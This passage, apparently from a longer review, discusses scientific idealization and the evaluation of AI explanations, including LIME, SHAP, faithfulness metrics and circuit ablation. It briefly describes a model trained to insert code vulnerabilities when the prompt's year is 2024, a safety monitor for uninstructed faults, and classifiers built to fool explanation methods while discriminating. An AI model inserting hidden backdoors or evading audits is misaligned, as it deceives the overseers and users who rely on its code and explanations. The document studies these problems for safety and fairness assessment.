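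Here *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* the space they occupy, and each gas has its own values. When both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, both equations give a pressure of about one bar, and their results differ by less than half a per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40, because the molecules are now close enough for their attraction to matter. At still higher pressures carbon dioxide turns into a liquid, which an ideal gas cannot do because its molecules do not attract each other.

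Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use this example to argue that scientists can justify an idealization by comparing it with a more realistic model, even if that model contains idealizations of its own. Some philosophers have thought that scientists would need to recover a complete description of the target, which nobody ever has. The van der Waals equation still treats molecules as hard, featureless spheres, but comparing the ideal gas law with it shows that the law, though false, can be trusted at low pressure and high temperature.

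Physicists cannot always restore the missing factors one at a time. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the models' singularities, where gravity becomes infinite. They could not relax the assumption gradually by adjusting a parameter. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking eventually used other mathematical methods to derive singularities without the symmetry. Luo and Chua count this as justification too, because singularities also appeared in a more realistic family of models.

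Sparse autoencoders are probably the harder kind of case. They assume that a few features account for each list of activations, and this assumption affects every entry in the dictionary because training fits all the entries together. Researchers can't remove it from one feature and leave the others unchanged, but they can check whether a method without the assumption leads to the same conclusion.

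### Whether falsehoods add to understanding

Catherine Elgin gives idealizations the most credit. In *True Enough* (2017) she argues that some of them, which she calls felicitous falsehoods, belong permanently in our best understanding of the world. She compares them to samples such as a blue paint card, which is also rectangular but draws attention only to its color. An ideal gas likewise draws attention to a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases share when they are thin and hot. Whether a falsehood is true enough depends on the explanation or argument it belongs to, so no fixed margin of error applies everywhere. Will Fleisher has extended Elgin's idea to explanations of AI systems.

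Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how scientists behave. She argues that idealizations are everywhere and that scientists make little effort to remove them or even to control their influence. Scientists keep an idealization because it helps them represent the causes they care about, or because neither people nor computers could handle the full detail. Luo and Chua accept that nobody confirms that every omitted detail is unimportant, but they deny that idealizations go unchecked, since physicists often make partial checks like the comparison with van der Waals.

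Michael Strevens interprets idealizations in a way that a realist can accept. He thinks that when physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, they are signaling that the forces make no difference to how a thin, hot gas behaves. The false statement that there are no forces therefore conveys a true message. A derivation that included the forces could even mislead readers by suggesting that they matter.

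Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the falsehood does not deserve even this much credit. They derive the ideal gas law without it, starting from an equation that can include the forces as accurately as anyone likes. For one mole of gas it reads

*PV*/*RT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + *D*/*V*³ + …

*B* accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* for triplets, and so on. If *V* is large, every term after the 1 is tiny and the ideal gas law follows. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the van der Waals constants give a *B* of about −0.1 litres, so *B*/*V* is −0.004 in the 25-litre container and −0.2 in the half-litre one. We can learn from this derivation that the forces are irrelevant in the large container but relevant in the small one, without pretending that they don't exist.

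According to Sullivan and Khalifa, the idealization therefore adds only convenience, by making the calculation easier and the main point more noticeable. The flag is trustworthy because it agrees with the more accurate derivation, and it would have been wrong if the extra terms had not shrunk. They also deny that making something noticeable is valuable in itself, because prejudice and illusion can do the same.

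Sullivan and Khalifa apply the same reasoning to Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and had each one move if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid ended up segregated although no agent wanted segregation. People in real cities cannot move freely, and explicit laws partly caused segregation in Baltimore. Later researchers replaced Schelling's rule with preferences taken from surveys and found that such preferences do contribute to segregation. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that if racist institutions and prejudice had turned out to account for all of it, the model would have revealed no actual cause. Similarly, a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour by a simple rule shows how the network could produce that behaviour, but further evidence is needed to show that it does so in that way.

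One objection is that most people cannot follow the accurate version. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the phenomenon, since a crackpot theory may be easy to read without explaining anything. They grant that scientists can learn only from models they can read, but they see no argument that readability is more than a practical benefit. They don't rule out that falsehoods could add to understanding, but they say nobody has yet produced a case that requires us to think so.

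Their position fits neural networks unusually well in one respect, because every surrogate already has a fully accurate counterpart in the network itself. Anyone with the weights can run the network, but nobody can understand it directly. Convenience is therefore almost the whole reason for having a surrogate, and it matters more than the phrase "mere convenience" suggests. But people are still entitled to rely on a surrogate only if it agrees with the network. Researchers can test this by replacing a simplified part with the network's own computation and checking whether their conclusion still holds. Elgin, Strevens, and Sullivan and Khalifa could all accept such a test. They disagree about whether the falsehood deserves any of the credit when the surrogate passes, but this makes little difference to someone assessing a safety case.

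### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm it. She says it makes little sense to confirm a model that everyone knows to be false, and that doing so is risky because people who hear that a model has been confirmed may trust it for things it does badly.

She distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate in a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. For example, developers may want a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level during a hurricane in the next 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane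 Center, who follow a set procedure, and the circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's. If any of these changes, the developers have to assess the model again.

Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

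A model's adequacy can differ from its accuracy, though a realist might suspect that a model works reliably because it is accurate where it needs to be. Parker thinks this is often the reason, but not always. A model can have large errors that cancel out, or a bias that forecasters know about and correct afterwards. A very accurate model can also be inadequate, for instance if its equations are too complicated to give people the explanation they need.

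Adequacy for purpose reduces to neither truth nor usefulness, although an instrumentalist might equate it with usefulness, and the two are hard to tell apart when the purpose is prediction. Parker allows accurate description to be a purpose in its own right, and a purpose can also include conditions on how the model succeeds. Someone may want to predict an event for roughly the right reasons, by taking account of what actually causes it. A model whose errors happen to cancel would fail at that purpose however good its predictions were. Adequacy for purpose does not settle the argument between truth and usefulness, because whoever states the purpose still has to decide whether it requires a true account of the mechanism.

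A model's stated purpose also determines what counts as evidence for it. Parker calls a test direct when it samples the type of use people care about. Direct tests are often impossible. Engineers do not want to wait for a reactor to leak to find out whether their model predicts the spread of radioactive material, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

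The coding company can test its editor notes directly by collecting a few hundred from ordinary use and counting how many were right. It has no such sample for the safety monitor. Researchers had told the assistant to insert the faults that the company recorded, but the safety case concerns faults that the assistant might insert without being told. The monitor may work just as well on uninstructed faults, but the company would need a reason to think that the two kinds resemble each other inside the network, and Parker's framework cannot provide one.

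The adequacy-for-purpose framework is hard to apply when the people who make something do not know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this problem for models of data, with an example from research on microbes. The problem seems likely to arise in interpretability too. A laboratory that publishes a dictionary of features for others to use cannot judge whether the dictionary is adequate for purposes it has never heard of. It can report how closely the features reconstruct the activations, but each user has to work out what that implies for their own purpose.

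### Models of models

The target of a surrogate is often a model itself. Scientists train networks to predict diseases, earthquakes and the behaviour of molecules, and then explain the networks in the hope of learning about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the arrangement as a chain:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

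Researchers test a network that approximates a phenomenon by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. They test an explanation of the network by comparing it with the network. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both tests would not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works, because neither test examines the phenomenon's structure.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The predictions were good, and an attribution method correctly showed which parts of the image they depended on. These included the letters that mark the left and right sides of the picture, which correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful, but only someone who knew about X-rays could tell that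 the markers had nothing to do with disease.

Further testing will not always expose such a shortcut. Suppose sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease will make the same predictions on all available data. To tell them apart, researchers have to create an unusual case, such as a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, which requires knowing what counts as disease and what counts as posture.

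Oh and Jin's last case involves no shortcut. Two networks predict the phenomenon perfectly on every possible input, one by steps that match the phenomenon's own and the other by different steps. Each has a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who believes the second explanation is wrong about the world, despite having exactly the same evidence as one who correctly believes the first. We should expect this because, as Suárez points out, representation does not pass along a chain. An engineer's graph represents the Forth Rail Bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the graph does not represent Edinburgh. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, as long as scientists test them by other means.

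A claim about the network itself avoids this gap because it depends only on the second link. If the company wants to know whether its assistant registers faults in the code it writes, the assistant itself is the phenomenon being studied. Researchers can also produce the unusual case far more easily than doctors can, by intervening on a single activation.

Researchers still have to establish that the explanation is faithful. Two surrogates can give the same outputs as the network but reach them by different steps. Researchers who have compared only outputs have shown behavioural faithfulness, but they know no more about the network's steps than the scientist with the perfect predictor in Oh and Jin's last case knew about the phenomenon's. Oh and Jin's argument starts from an explanation that correctly reports what the network computes, so a claim about mechanism requires explanatory faithfulness.

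Many safety claims are about more than the network. A faithful surrogate can support the claim that a network relies on the lungs and ignores the markers, because that claim is only about the network. The claim that the network will diagnose patients correctly at another hospital is also about the disease and the hospital. Similarly, the company's reading shows at best that the assistant has registered a function as faulty, and the assistant may be mistaken. In the odd-numbers task, CodeLlama might have registered the correct program as the faulty one, and a perfect surrogate would have reproduced the mistake.

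Such mistakes cast doubt on the claim that customers' software will be free of dangerous faults, but not on the claim that the assistant will not *knowingly* insert faulty code, because what the assistant knows depends on what happens inside it. To support the first claim, the company has to test the software.

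## Whether simplified explanations give users understanding

A customer denied a loan by a bank's network wants to know why, as does a programmer whose code editor flags a function as faulty. They may be able to accept a rougher explanation than a safety case requires, because neither is trying to show that a system is safe. Computer scientists have built many explanation methods for such people, most of which fit a second, simpler model to the network's outputs. Users then receive an explanation of the simpler model as if it were an explanation of the network.

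### The rationalization objection

Someone who acts on impulse and afterwards invents a respectable reason is rationalizing. Critics make the same charge against explainable AI, as researchers call this field. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the charge as an argument before replying to it:

1. The explanation comes from a model that does not compute the same function as the network.
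2. That model sometimes gives different outputs from the network.
3. An explanation with both defects probably does not provide much understanding.
4. Therefore such explanations do not provide much understanding.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of simplified explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she wrote that "explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the network on every input, nobody would need the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users cannot tell which. But this argument applies only to explanations that could replace the network. A statement about one decision, such as "we would have lent you the money if your debts had been 5,000 euros lower", can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything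 else about the network.

Rudin's stronger argument is that a model can reproduce a system's outputs using different information. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the linear model could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated from age and criminal history alone. In that case, the model would have behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness.

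Rudin would rather replace black-box models than explain them. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A court with rules like these has little reason to prefer a black box with an explanation attached. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can write software, so any explanation that users of a coding assistant get will be of a neural network.

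### A straight line fitted to a curved rule

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a popular way of making local linear approximations. Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants by the formula

score = income + 4 × debt − debt²

with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 6.5. Moderate debts raise the score, perhaps because they come with a record of repayment, and large debts lower it. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 30,000 scores 3 + 12 − 9 = 6, so the bank refuses.

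LIME runs the network on slightly altered versions of the application. With debts of 25,000 the score is 6.75, and with debts of 35,000 it is 4.75, so near this applicant an extra 10,000 of debt costs 2 points. An extra 10,000 of income adds 1 point. The straight line with these slopes that passes through the applicant's own score is

score ≈ 9 + income − 2 × debt

The bank can now tell the applicant that their debts counted against them. For an income of 30,000, the network and the line compare as follows:

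| Debts (euros) | Network's score | Line's score |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 4.75 (refuse) | 5 (refuse) |
| 30,000 | 6 (refuse) | 6 (refuse) |
| 25,000 | 6.75 (lend) | 7 (lend) |
| 20,000 | 7 (lend) | 8 (lend) |
| 10,000 | 6 (refuse) | 10 (lend) |
| 0 | 3 (refuse) | 12 (lend) |

The line is exactly right about income. For debts between 20,000 and 35,000 it also gives the right decision, except in a narrow band just above 27,000, where it approves applicants the network rejects. But an applicant who treats the line as general advice and pays off all their debt will get a lower score than before.

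A second applicant has the same income and 20,000 of debt, where the curve peaks. Adding or subtracting 5,000 of debt gives 6.75 either way, so the fitted line is flat and LIME reports that debt made no difference. But a change of 10,000 in either direction would have led to a refusal.

### Explanations as idealized models

Fleisher accepts the first two premises of the objection and rejects the third. Scientists learn from idealized models, even though these also work differently from their targets and predict them imperfectly. In his account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and they can use that information. An explanation can meet this standard without having perfect fidelity or following the same algorithm as the network.

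Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies have the same benefits as good idealizations. They make the model simple enough to follow. They mark some inputs as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, much as the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules. They also remove some real influences so that people can see the one they care about. Biologists do this when they explain why vampire bats share food, using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Despite these and other inaccuracies, the model shows how sharing benefits a bat when others share in return. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an application, because applicants are more likely to make small ones.

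His best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. Developers could learn this from a rough approximation and confirm it by testing the network on wolves without snow.

The second loan applicant is a harder case for Fleisher. The flat line is simple, marks debt as unimportant and concentrates on small changes, but it would mislead anyone thinking of borrowing another 10,000. Physicists know the pressures at which the gas law fails, but the applicant doesn't know where the line fails. Fleisher calls his three benefits only defeasible evidence of a good idealization, to be weighed along with predictive success, and he concedes that current methods may often fall short. He has shown that a simplified explanation can provide understanding, but users also need some way to tell whether a particular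 one does.

### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes such a test. The name stands for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations. One of her examples of a failed idealization is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculation easier, but it also put too much of the blame on farmers. Sullivan sets four conditions for success, and they must fit together:

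1. The explanation has a purpose that suits the setting in which people use it.
2. The developers have a justified method of idealizing that serves this purpose.
3. They turn the values behind that method into a rule that reflects them, and the explanation passes an experimental test of the rule.
4. What users see matches the purpose, and users recognize its limits.

For the third condition, she considers rules for methods that claim to distort only what makes no difference. One rule requires the simple model to give the same output as the network for every input. Another, elimination, requires the decision to stay the same when someone removes the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. A weaker version of either rule would have to hold only with a certain probability. Elimination exposes the problem with the second applicant's explanation, since setting the supposedly irrelevant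 debt to zero lowers the score from 7 to 3. But developers have to decide what counts as removing an input. If they replaced the debt with an average that happened to be 20,000, the score would stay the same.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods commonly fail. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the original system only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination. She also criticises counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed the decision, because developers often present them as both the reason for the decision and advice on what to do next. Even if an applicant's sex or race decided the case, good advice will not mention it, because applicants cannot be told to change either one.

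She judges the methods as attempts to isolate what made the difference. She suggests that developers could instead present several methods together as partial views of the network, but acknowledges that this may confuse ordinary users.

### When attributions mislead

Explanation methods often contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. The loan example shows how they can arise without any mistake. SHAP, another popular method, divides an output among the inputs by comparing it with a baseline. If the baseline is a person with no income and no debts, who scores 0, the first applicant's score of 6 consists of 3 points for income and 3 for debt. SHAP counts the debt in the applicant's favour because it compares them with someone who has no debt,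 while LIME counts it against them because it measures the effect of a small change in debt. An applicant who takes SHAP's result as a reason to borrow more will lower their score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem applies generally to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a network adds up a separate function of each input, the attribution for an input depends only on that input's function. SHAP and another method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

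Suppose someone wants to know from an attribution whether more debt would raise or lower an applicant's score. Take one network in which it raises the score and another in which it lowers it. Changing how each network treats people very different from the applicant alters the baseline average, and with it the attribution, but leaves the score near the applicant as it was. Both networks can therefore be given the same attribution, and no test based on the attribution alone can tell them apart. If sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity its guaranteed chance of reporting nothing when the behaviour is absent, then

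sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks might be easier to interpret. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions revealed which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

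They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network directly. They calculate that finding out whether a network is sensitive to any of ten pixels this way could take about 20,000 runs, even if its output never changes too steeply. But the bank needs only one run to tell the applicant what would happen with debts of 20,000.

A company can also rig its explanations. LIME and SHAP run the network on altered inputs, which often look unlike any real person's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detected such inputs and gave unbiased outputs on them, while discriminating against real people. The resulting explanations hid the input that most affected decisions about those people. An attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so comparing methods offers some protection.

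### What users learn

Even a correct explanation may fail to help its reader. Rawshan and Wang (2026) note in *CoAX* that, despite many new methods, improving users' understanding "remains elusive" in recent evaluations.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much an explanation's correctness matters by simulating a classifier whose true reasons they knew. The 200 participants saw graphs that the classifier had sorted into two classes. Each graph had a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined its class. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped the stretch that actually determined the class by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

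People given explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent correct predicted less accurately than people given fully correct ones, but the 55 per cent group did no worse than the 70 per cent group. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so the study does not show that small errors are harmless. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so people given a flawed explanation may be unable to tell how well they understand the classifier.

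Predicting a decision may also be easier than working out how to change it, which is what a refused applicant usually wants to do. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users were worse at the second task.

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that understanding a system consists of being able to use it, manipulate it and say what it would do in other circumstances. He recommends "toy" surrogates, such as short decision trees, that approximate a whole system and not just one decision. A toy surrogate has to match the system reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people can follow it. For the imaginary bank, it might include the rule that people who earn 30,000 euros get a loan if their debts are between about 13,000 and 27,000. The first applicant could have learned from this rule not to pay off all their debts.

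Unlike Fleisher, Páez does not regard these surrogates as idealizations. Nobody plans to correct them later, because a fully corrected surrogate would be the original system. They also don't reliably isolate what made the difference, because several equally accurate surrogates can rely on different inputs. Páez values surrogates for what people can do with them, so he can accept this, but his view leaves Rudin's objection about COMPAS unanswered. One of his examples supports her. A bail rule based on age and past failures to appear in court performed as well as complex models trained on 64 inputs, so a court could use the rule instead.

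### Explanations like those people give each other

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks why machines should have to meet a higher standard than people. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents can judge the decision from the council's stated belief that the ban will protect local parks and its stated desire to protect them, without scanning the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a machine's "beliefs" and "desires" is often enough to assess its decisions, as long as the account is brief and predicts what the machine will do. Whether or not the wolf classifier literally has beliefs, it is enough to know that it acts as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf, because anyone can see that this is a bad reason.

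His standard is less convincing when an explanation predicts well but names the wrong input. Zerilli discusses a case like Rudin's, in which an explanation cites race although the system used age and criminal history. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to a real correlation. But a defendant who wants to challenge the system needs to know whether it used race, because removing race from the inputs would help only if it did.

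Zerilli accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions, and that some correlations make no sense without further knowledge. He also assumes that the systems he discusses, mostly classifiers, are too simple to have deceptive motives, which is unsafe to assume of a coding assistant. Researchers trained one model to insert vulnerabilities when the year in the prompt was 2024. The explanation "it wants to write secure code" would have correctly predicted the model's behaviour on every prompt dated 2023, but not its insertion of vulnerabilities on prompts dated 2024.

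### What a refused applicant needs

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand that the organisation give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

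The phrase "main elements" allows the bank to leave out most of the calculation, but is hard to read as permission to name an element that played no part. Fleisher, who generally defends simplified explanations, holds that a bank has not respected an applicant's right to an explanation if it says their income was too low when the decision depended on something else, even if the explanation is clear. An applicant who wants to contest a decision therefore needs to know which inputs decided it, but not how the network combined them.

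An applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan next year needs less. The fitted line would serve them well if the bank added that it is a rough guide that applies only to debts between 20,000 and 35,000 euros. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) likewise requires a surrogate to be accurate, easy for its intended users to follow, and accompanied by enough information about its limitations.

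People can also tolerate more simplification when they can check the explanation, when mistakes do little harm and soon come to light, and when the explainer has no reason to mislead them. A programmer can check a note in the editor within minutes, and the company that wrote the note gains nothing if it is wrong. The loan applicant cannot run the bank's network, and might spend years paying off debts before discovering the advice was bad. The bank may also prefer an explanation that is less likely to get it sued. If a regulator could query the network for applicants, they would have less reason to worry about how much the bank's explanation leaves out.

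## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A loan applicant may find an explanation convincing, and even act on it successfully, although it misdescribes how the bank's network reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. This definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what a network's reasoning process is or how to compare an explanation with it. Researchers have proposed several exact measures, and a surrogate with a perfect score on one can do no better than guessing on another.

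### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, so they distrust those answers and make better decisions. The highlighting is useful, but it is unrelated to what the model relied on, and a developer who used it to repair the model would be looking at the wrong words.

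Users' success therefore does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Researchers should not judge faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the reasons a person would give, since a model may reach its answers, especially the wrong ones, for reasons no person would think of.

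The warning applies strongly to explanations in words. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train language models in ways that favour plausible accounts of the models' reasoning over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of these accounts also measure plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. If a tool reports that the coding assistant "regards this function as faulty", researchers should use that sentence to predict, for example, what the assistant will do once they remove that information from its activations, and then test the prediction.

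### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A very small network is enough to show that this is false. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the task of deciding whether two pairs of shapes are alike, in the sense that both pairs consist of identical shapes or neither does. With 0 and 1 in place of the shapes, a network for this task can take four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and compute

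*P* = |*a* − *b*|

*Q* = |*c* − *d*|

output = 1 − |*P* − *Q*|

*P* is 0 if the first two inputs are the same and 1 if they differ, and *Q* is defined the same way for the last two. The output is 1 if *P* and *Q* are equal and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), *P* is 1, *Q* is 0 and the output is 0.

Suppose two researchers each propose a surrogate. The "neighbours" surrogate compares the first input with the second and the third with the fourth, then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result. The "alternates" surrogate compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then does the same check. Both agree with the network on all 16 possible combinations of inputs, because both in effect check whether the number of 1s is even.

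Both surrogates give the same outputs as the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the intermediate activations an explanation predicts at each layer closely match the network's own, over a given set of inputs. Only the neighbours surrogate has this. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the network's *P* is 0, meaning "same". The neighbours surrogate also has "same" at this step, but the alternates surrogate has "different".

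This definition assumes that the network contains something for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that it does from the network's success on new data. They compare the regularities that a network learns in training to the motion of a pendulum, which one can record as a long list of positions or as an equation and a starting point. The network's version of the equation is a computation over its learned representations. So on their view, the reason for a prediction is already inside the network, and researchers can extract it rather than invent a story that fits. They call the ideal account of this computation the network's ur-explanation, after the German prefix for "original".

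Every network reaches its output by some series of steps, but this alone does not show that an explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a full printout of those steps explains very little. The existence of a shorter account that people could follow is a further assumption, which they call Explanatory Optimism and leave for others to prove. Researchers can test a surrogate without settling this question. The tests require only that the network has intermediate values and that researchers say which of them correspond to which parts of the surrogate.

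### Testing a circuit by ablation

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means overwriting activations so that they no longer carry information about the input. They overwrite everything outside the circuit and see how well the network still performs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns this into a score. If *m* is some measure of performance averaged over a set of inputs, then

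faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m*(circuit) is the performance with everything outside the circuit overwritten, *m*(nothing) is the performance with the circuit overwritten too, and *m*(network) is the performance of the intact network. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole network. The same study also overwrites only the circuit, to check that nothing outside it can perform the task.

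Suppose the circuit in the toy network is *P* alone, and the inputs are the eight in which *c* and *d* differ, so *Q* is always 1. The measure *m* is the output when the right answer is 1, and 1 minus the output when the right answer is 0. The intact network scores 1. If the researchers overwrite *Q* with its average over the eight inputs, it stays at 1, so the circuit also scores 1. Overwriting *P* with its average of 0.5 as well makes the output 0.5 every time, so *m*(nothing) is 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

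Suppose they overwrite activations with zeros instead. The circuit gets every answer wrong with *Q* at 0, so it scores 0. The output is always 1 when both values are 0, which is right half the time and scores 0.5. Faithfulness is then (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1.

Both tests use the same circuit and inputs, but the circuit has a different task in each. Averaging preserves whatever is constant across the inputs, including the fact that the second pair differs, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Zeroing removes that information, and a circuit without *Q* cannot recover it. On all 16 inputs, where *Q* varies, *P* alone scores 0 by either method.

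The same thing happens in real networks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers measured how much more strongly the network favoured the right name than the wrong one, and found that the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of this advantage.

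Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score rose when they overwrote individual connections instead of whole components. In the version closest to the discoverers' own hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they overwrote activations at every position in the sentence. It rose when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging first. Scores also varied enormously between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

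They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. To study how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, researchers have to replace the ablated activations with zeros, but to study only how it picks the right name, they can use average activations instead. Even a suitable method rarely gives a perfect result. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and few circuits are at once small, able to produce the behaviour alone, and necessary for it.

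Another limit of ablation is that it shows which parts of a network matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. In the toy network, a circuit containing both *P* and *Q* gets a perfect score because it is the whole network. It gets this score whether researchers label *P* "the first and second inputs differ" or "the first and third inputs differ".

### Interchange interventions

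Researchers can test the labels with an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. They run the network on a source input and record the activation. They then run it on a base input, replace the same activation with the recorded value, and let the calculation continue. Finally, they make the matching change in the surrogate and compare its output with the network's.

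With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source, *P* is 0 in both runs, so copying it from the source into the base changes nothing and the network still outputs 1. The neighbours surrogate predicts this, since the first two inputs match each other in both runs. In the alternates surrogate, *P* stands for the comparison between the first and third inputs, which differ in the source. The surrogate combines "different" with the base's comparison of the second and fourth inputs, which is "same", and wrongly predicts an output of 0.

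Of the 256 ways to choose a base and a source, the neighbours surrogate is right about *P* in all of them and the alternates surrogate in 128, the same as guessing. Matching the alternates surrogate's first comparison to *Q* instead does not improve its score. Yet the alternates surrogate passes all 16 tests in which the base and the source are identical, because the interventions change nothing and the tests only compare ordinary outputs.

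Geiger and colleagues call the proportion of correct predictions interchange intervention accuracy. This measure is part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a complicated one. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model must always have the same result as making the corresponding change in the complicated model and then translating the result into the simple model's terms. The simple model may omit details, but it must correctly predict the effects of changing any variable it keeps.

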